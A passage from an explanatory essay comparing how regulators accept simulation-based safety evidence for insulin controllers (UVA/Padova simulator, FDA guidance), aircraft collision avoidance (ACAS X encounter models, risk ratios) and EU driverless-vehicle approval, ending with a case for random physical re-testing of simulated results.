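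The variety matters because a safe dose for one person can be dangerous for another. Suppose an adult and a small child both have a glucose level of 200 milligrams per decilitre. One unit of insulin might lower the adult's level to 160 but the child's to 50, which is dangerously low. An experiment on a few dogs or pigs wouldn't reveal this difference.

The equations came from meal tests on 204 people without diabetes, in which researchers used tracers to follow glucose into and out of the blood. The developers then adapted the model to type 1 diabetes and compared its glucose swings after meals with those of real patients. In 2014 Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues found that a newer version could reproduce 96 glucose records from 24 patients in a clinical trial.

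The FDA still required human trials. In one of the first, Kovatchev, Cobelli and colleagues (2010) tested a controller that they had designed entirely in simulation on 20 adults in the United States, Italy and France. Overnight episodes of low glucose fell from 23 with the patients' usual treatment to 5 with the controller. In a later, much longer trial, Brown, Kovatchev and colleagues (2019) followed 168 people for six months. The share of time with a healthy glucose level rose from 61% to 71% in the group with automated insulin delivery and stayed at 59% in the control group.

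Simulation therefore let researchers start human trials sooner, but it didn't answer the questions those trials were for. The early virtual patients didn't exercise or fall ill, and their insulin sensitivity didn't change during the day until a later version added this. Human trials also showed how people use the system at home, where they forget to announce meals and sometimes ignore alarms.

### The FDA's current guidance

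In 2023 the FDA published general guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. Under this guidance, a manufacturer first states the question it wants to answer and the model's role in answering it. The manufacturer then assesses the *model risk*, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. Higher-risk models need stronger supporting evidence.

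For example, a model that helps engineers choose between two pump designs before laboratory tests poses little risk, because those tests would reveal a bad choice. If the same model replaces the tests, its influence is much greater, and the manufacturer needs more evidence to support it, even though the equations haven't changed.

The guidance covers models based on physics or biological mechanisms, but not stand-alone machine-learning models. For example, it covers the equations for a virtual patient, but a neural network that generates glucose curves from past records would need a different justification. The EU driving rules don't make this distinction in their credibility assessment, so a manufacturer that uses a generative world model has to meet the same requirements as one that uses a conventional simulator.

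### Near-collisions in the air

Mid-air collisions are so rare that no programme of test flights could measure whether a warning system prevents them. The developers of ACAS X, the US system designed to replace TCAS, therefore estimated its effect in simulation. ACAS X uses a table of advice to pilots, such as "climb" or "descend", that doesn't change in flight. A computer calculated the table by weighing the risk of collision against the drawbacks of unnecessary warnings.

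To test aircraft collision warning systems, Kochenderfer, Edwards and colleagues (2010) developed encounter models from a large set of US radar data, as they describe in *Airspace Encounter Models for Estimating Collision Risk*. An encounter model is a Bayesian network that gives the probability of each combination of altitude, speed, climb rate and turn when two aircraft come close. A program draws an encounter from the model and simulates it with and without the warning system.

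The result is a *near mid-air collision* if the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The main measure of safety is the

risk ratio = near-collisions with the system / near-collisions without it

Suppose a million simulated encounters lead to 2,000 near-collisions without the system and 200 with it. The risk ratio is 0.1, so the system cuts the risk by 90%. Of the 200, perhaps 150 would have happened anyway, and the system caused the other 50 by sending an aircraft into another's path. Safety studies report the two groups separately because a system that creates new collisions needs a different fix from one that warns too late.

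This is also why the simulations have to be so large. With 200 near-collisions, random error is about 14% either way at 95% confidence. With 10,000 encounters, the testers would expect only two near-collisions with the system in use and could conclude very little about its safety.

The weakest part of such a simulation is probably the pilot model. Testers commonly assume that a pilot starts to follow the advice after five seconds, but real pilots may respond later or not at all. In 2002, one crew flying over Überlingen, Germany, received a TCAS advisory to climb but followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend. Their aircraft hit another, and 71 people died. Simulations also have to include pilots who do not follow the advice.

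The FAA, the US aviation authority, also flew prototypes of ACAS X. Flights can show that the sensors, computer and pilots work together, but not how often the system prevents a collision. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues calculated when each piece of advice is safe under precise assumptions, and checked the system's table of advice against the results. An early version of ACAS X gave conflicting advice in some cases. An average risk ratio can hide such cases if they are rare in the encounter model.

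### What European aviation guidance asks of machine learning

*Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), from the European aviation safety agency, EASA, adds a process called *learning assurance* to the usual development steps. Developers have to define the operational design domain, show that their training and test data represent it, and verify the trained model again after installing it on its final hardware.

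Developers who train a runway-recognition network on simulated images still have to show that the images represent real approaches, including haze and low sun. Because the final check is on the hardware, a fully virtual test can provide only part of the evidence. In November 2025 EASA proposed more formal rules on trustworthy AI, based on this work. PRISSMA's protocol for road transport also refers to aviation's learning-assurance process.

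### Why the street is the hardest case

The three sectors let simulation replace different things.

| Sector | What simulation replaces | What still has to be real |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin delivery (US) | Animal trials before the first human trials | Human trials |
| Collision warnings for aircraft | A direct measurement of collision risk, which would be impossible | Radar data for the model, flight tests and monitoring in use |
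| Driverless vehicles (EU) | Some physical tests beyond the legal minimum | The minimum track and road tests, audits and reports from use |

The UVA/Padova simulator mainly has to predict one quantity, blood glucose, from meals and insulin. Glucose changes over minutes, and researchers can measure it in real patients. An encounter between aircraft has more variables, but radar records nearly all of them. The records also show how often each kind of encounter occurs, so testers can turn failures in simulation into an estimate of real risk. Nobody has comparable records of every pedestrian who steps into a street or every driver who hesitates.

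The system's inputs also matter. An insulin controller receives a glucose reading, and ACAS X receives estimates of where other aircraft are and how they move. Developers can check those few numbers directly. A driverless car receives images with millions of pixels, and its network may react to a detail that the simulator's designers thought unimportant. If an aircraft had to detect others with a camera, testers would need realistic images of distant aircraft against clouds as well as a model of their flight paths.

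A small model can still leave out something dangerous, such as a patient who goes running or a pilot who ignores a warning, but its developers can list most of these omissions and test them separately. The EU seems to be taking the same approach to roads, since it decided to begin large-scale approval with slow cars in parking areas, where fewer things can happen than on an open street.

### Wider acceptance or more independent checks?

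Supporters of wider acceptance can point to the cost of the alternatives. Kovatchev and colleagues argue that simulation rules out poor insulin controllers cheaply and speeds up development. The physical tests it replaces are also imperfect models. A pig may respond to insulin differently from a child with diabetes, and a foam dummy on a pulley can't suddenly change course as a pedestrian might.

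FDA researchers have shown that simulation might replace human trials as well as animal trials. In a 2018 study known as VICTRE, Badano and colleagues compared two kinds of breast X-ray on 2,986 virtual patients, using a computer program to read the images. The newer method performed better, as it had in a comparative trial with real patients. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the result of the human trial, and predicting a result before anyone knew it would be stronger evidence.

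Others want regulators to be more cautious. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomes the UN rules but calls them a beginning, not "the definitive validation" of the technology. Missy Cummings's objection to checking a virtual world with the data used to build it also applies to approval. Under the EU rules, the manufacturer builds the simulator, chooses the comparison scenarios, sets the threshold and writes the report. An authority that only reads the report could overlook an error that the manufacturer made in all four steps.

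The case for independent checks seems stronger for driverless cars than for insulin controllers. Every insulin controller that passed in the UVA/Padova simulator then went into supervised human trials, which could expose the simulator's mistakes before the product went on sale. Before a driverless car is released, the authority independently checks its behaviour mainly through the minimum track and road tests, which cover few of the conditions that the manufacturer has only simulated.

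Authorities could check simulated evidence better by randomly choosing some of the simulated tests that the car passed, after the manufacturer has submitted its results, and repeating them on a track. Even 30 such tests would probably expose a simulator that is often wrong, though they couldn't show that a car is safe. EU authorities can already request additional scenarios and carry out physical tests of the simulator, so they could start doing this under the present rules.
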